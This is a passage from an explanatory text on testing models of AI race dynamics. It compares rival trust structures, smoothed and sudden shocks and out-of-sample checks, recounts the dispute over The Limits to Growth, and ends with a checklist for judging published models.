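| Straight line | 44% | 17% |
| S-curve, trust starts low | 32% | 37% |
| S-curve, trust starts high | 89% | 6% |

Sampling only the straight line would give a risk range of 0% to 49%, which excludes the low-trust state on the S-curve, where the risk is between 51% and 55%. More samples would make the 17% estimate more precise but would still miss that state. Averaging the three rows would not help much either, because the result depends on how much weight each row gets and would hide the two very different possible outcomes that a policymaker needs to know about.

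To compare rival structures fairly, a modeller first fits each to the same record. Suppose developers have long had a trust level of 0.10 and a safety share of 10%. The S-curve fits this record, and so does a straight line with its floor lowered to 0.03, because 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.10. Both imply a ten-year risk of about 55% if nothing changes, so the modeller can't use either the record or the forecast to distinguish them.

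The two models do predict different results from temporary efforts. Doubling v for four years raises trust permanently in the S-curve model but not in the straight-line model. A trial of inspections between two companies, followed for a few years after it ended, would therefore be better evidence of which structure is right than another decade of data without such a trial. When two models fit equally well, looking for a case where their predictions differ is often the most useful thing a modeller can do.

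Testing a different model structure can be quick. Currie's main model assumes that each extra unit of AI use adds the same hazard, though Currie doubts that this is what would deter racing in practice. In a footnote, Currie instead assumes that each unit is more dangerous than the last, and reports that the outcomes respond to the other parameters in a fairly similar way. This supports the direction of the thesis's findings, such as that a larger lead makes the race safer, but not the size of the effects. When titotal ran the same kind of test on *AI 2027*, refitting its data with other curves, the answer changed.

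### Sudden events

As with incidents in the model of pausing AI, replacing occasional shocks with a steady average can change the outcome of the running example. Suppose that developers are at the high-trust equilibrium and that a scandal cuts trust by 0.45 once every ten years on average. A modeller who wants to keep the equations smooth might subtract the average loss, 0.045 a year:

dT/dt = s − T − 0.045

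Trust then settles at about 0.68 instead of 0.75, the safety share stays above 70% and the chance of disaster remains zero forever.

When scandals are modelled as sudden jumps, the first one cuts trust from 0.75 to 0.30, which is below the tipping point, so trust keeps falling. The chance of at least one scandal within ten years is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, so the version with jumps shows a likely collapse of trust where the smooth version shows permanent safety. Disaster would still take some years to become possible, because the developers would first use up the safety margin they had built while trust was high.

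Adding jumps to a simulation is easy. In each short time step, the computer draws a random number to decide whether an event occurs, and the modeller repeats the run thousands of times. Deciding how people respond to the event is harder. OpenAI reports that growth in its safety work picked up significantly after its response to the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, so some shocks push developers towards safety. A model will be too pessimistic if it includes scandals that destroy trust but leaves out shocks that restore developers' caution.

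### Testing against the past

Testing a model on data that wasn't used to calibrate it is more informative than checking how well it fits the calibration data. One way to do this is to calibrate the model on data up to some date, run it forward, and compare its predictions with later data and with the predictions of a simple rule, such as extending the recent trend. If the model isn't more accurate than the simple rule, there is little reason to trust its extra equations.

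Mozilla's fit gives a forecast of this sort. In it, open models' time horizons double every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5 months, with open models 4.4 months behind. If both trends continue, open models would catch up in about 11 months, around August 2027. There is already reason to doubt this, because Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows no sign of the gap closing. It lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

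A model can forecast correctly even if its mechanism is wrong. OpenAI's perplexity figures improved much faster in 2026, as an equation with φ above 1 would predict. But OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. Fitting φ to that curve would therefore overstate how much AI sped up its own development.

The risk equation is the hardest to test, because the absence of a disaster so far is compatible with almost any hazard rate. In the low-trust run, the chance of disaster within the first three years is only about 7%. An observer who initially considered the low-trust and high-trust versions equally likely would still give the low-trust version a 48% chance after three years without a disaster.

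### The dispute over The Limits to Growth

System dynamics has had a long public argument about such tests. In 1972, Donella Meadows and colleagues published *The Limits to Growth*, a study for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business leaders. Their model, World3, built on earlier work by Forrester and linked population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the standard run, growth continued into the twenty-first century, and then output and population fell steeply. When the team doubled the resources, pollution caused a collapse instead. They presented the runs as patterns of behaviour rather than exact predictions.

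Economists objected that the conclusion was built into the equations. In *Measurement without Data*, a 1973 critique of Forrester's earlier world model, William Nordhaus complained that Forrester had not tested the model's relationships against evidence. Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had compared single relationships from the model with data that reflected several influences at once. A University of Sussex group reran World3 for *Models of Doom* and found that steady technological improvement of a few per cent a year could postpone or prevent the collapse.

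Simple arithmetic shows why that one change matters so much. Take a resource that would last 100 years at today's rate of use. If use grows by 4% a year, it lasts ln(1 + 0.04 × 100)/0.04, or 40 years. Five times as much would last only 76 years, so better data on reserves would hardly alter the conclusion. But if efficiency also improves by 6% a year, yearly use shrinks by 2%, and the resource never runs out because all future use adds up to 50 years' worth at today's rate. The Sussex group's steady improvement was also an assumption, and the underlying disagreement was about whether technology would keep pace with growth. Modellers of AI face much the same question about whether safety will keep pace with capability.

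Later researchers compared World3 with what had happened. Graham Turner found in 2008 that data for 1970 to 2000 matched the standard run more closely than the runs with far better technology or deliberate stabilisation. Using newer data in 2021, Gaya Herrington found the closest matches in two other runs, one with doubled resources in which pollution causes a collapse, and one in which technology prevents a collapse but growth still ends. Half a century of data had made some scenarios look less likely but had not settled whether a collapse was coming, because the years that would decide it in each run were still in the future. When Nebel and colleagues recalibrated the model to recent data in 2023, it again produced overshoot and collapse. The collapse therefore doesn't depend on the original numbers, but recalibrating a model can't show whether its equations are right.

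The comparisons rebut the charge that World3 was worthless as a description of growth. They give weaker support to its forecast of decline, since many models can match a rising curve. Similarly, if a model of an AI race reproduces the recent growth of capability, this shows that it can describe that growth, but is weaker support for any change in trend it forecasts.

### A checklist for published models

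- **Reproduction:** Can an outsider recalculate one headline figure, by hand or from published code, and does it survive a shorter time step?
- **Boundary:** Could the model have produced the opposite conclusion, or does it leave out the actor or response that would have led there?
- **Sources of the numbers:** Which did the modellers measure, which did they borrow from another field and which did they choose, and how much does the result depend on the chosen ones?
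- **Sampling:** If the model reports a percentage of runs, would equally reasonable ranges or starting values change it much?
- **Structure:** Did the modellers replace at least one doubtful equation with a plausible rival and report what happened?
- **Shocks:** Does the conclusion survive if rare events arrive suddenly instead of as an average?
- **Prediction:** What could people observe before any disaster that would count against the model?
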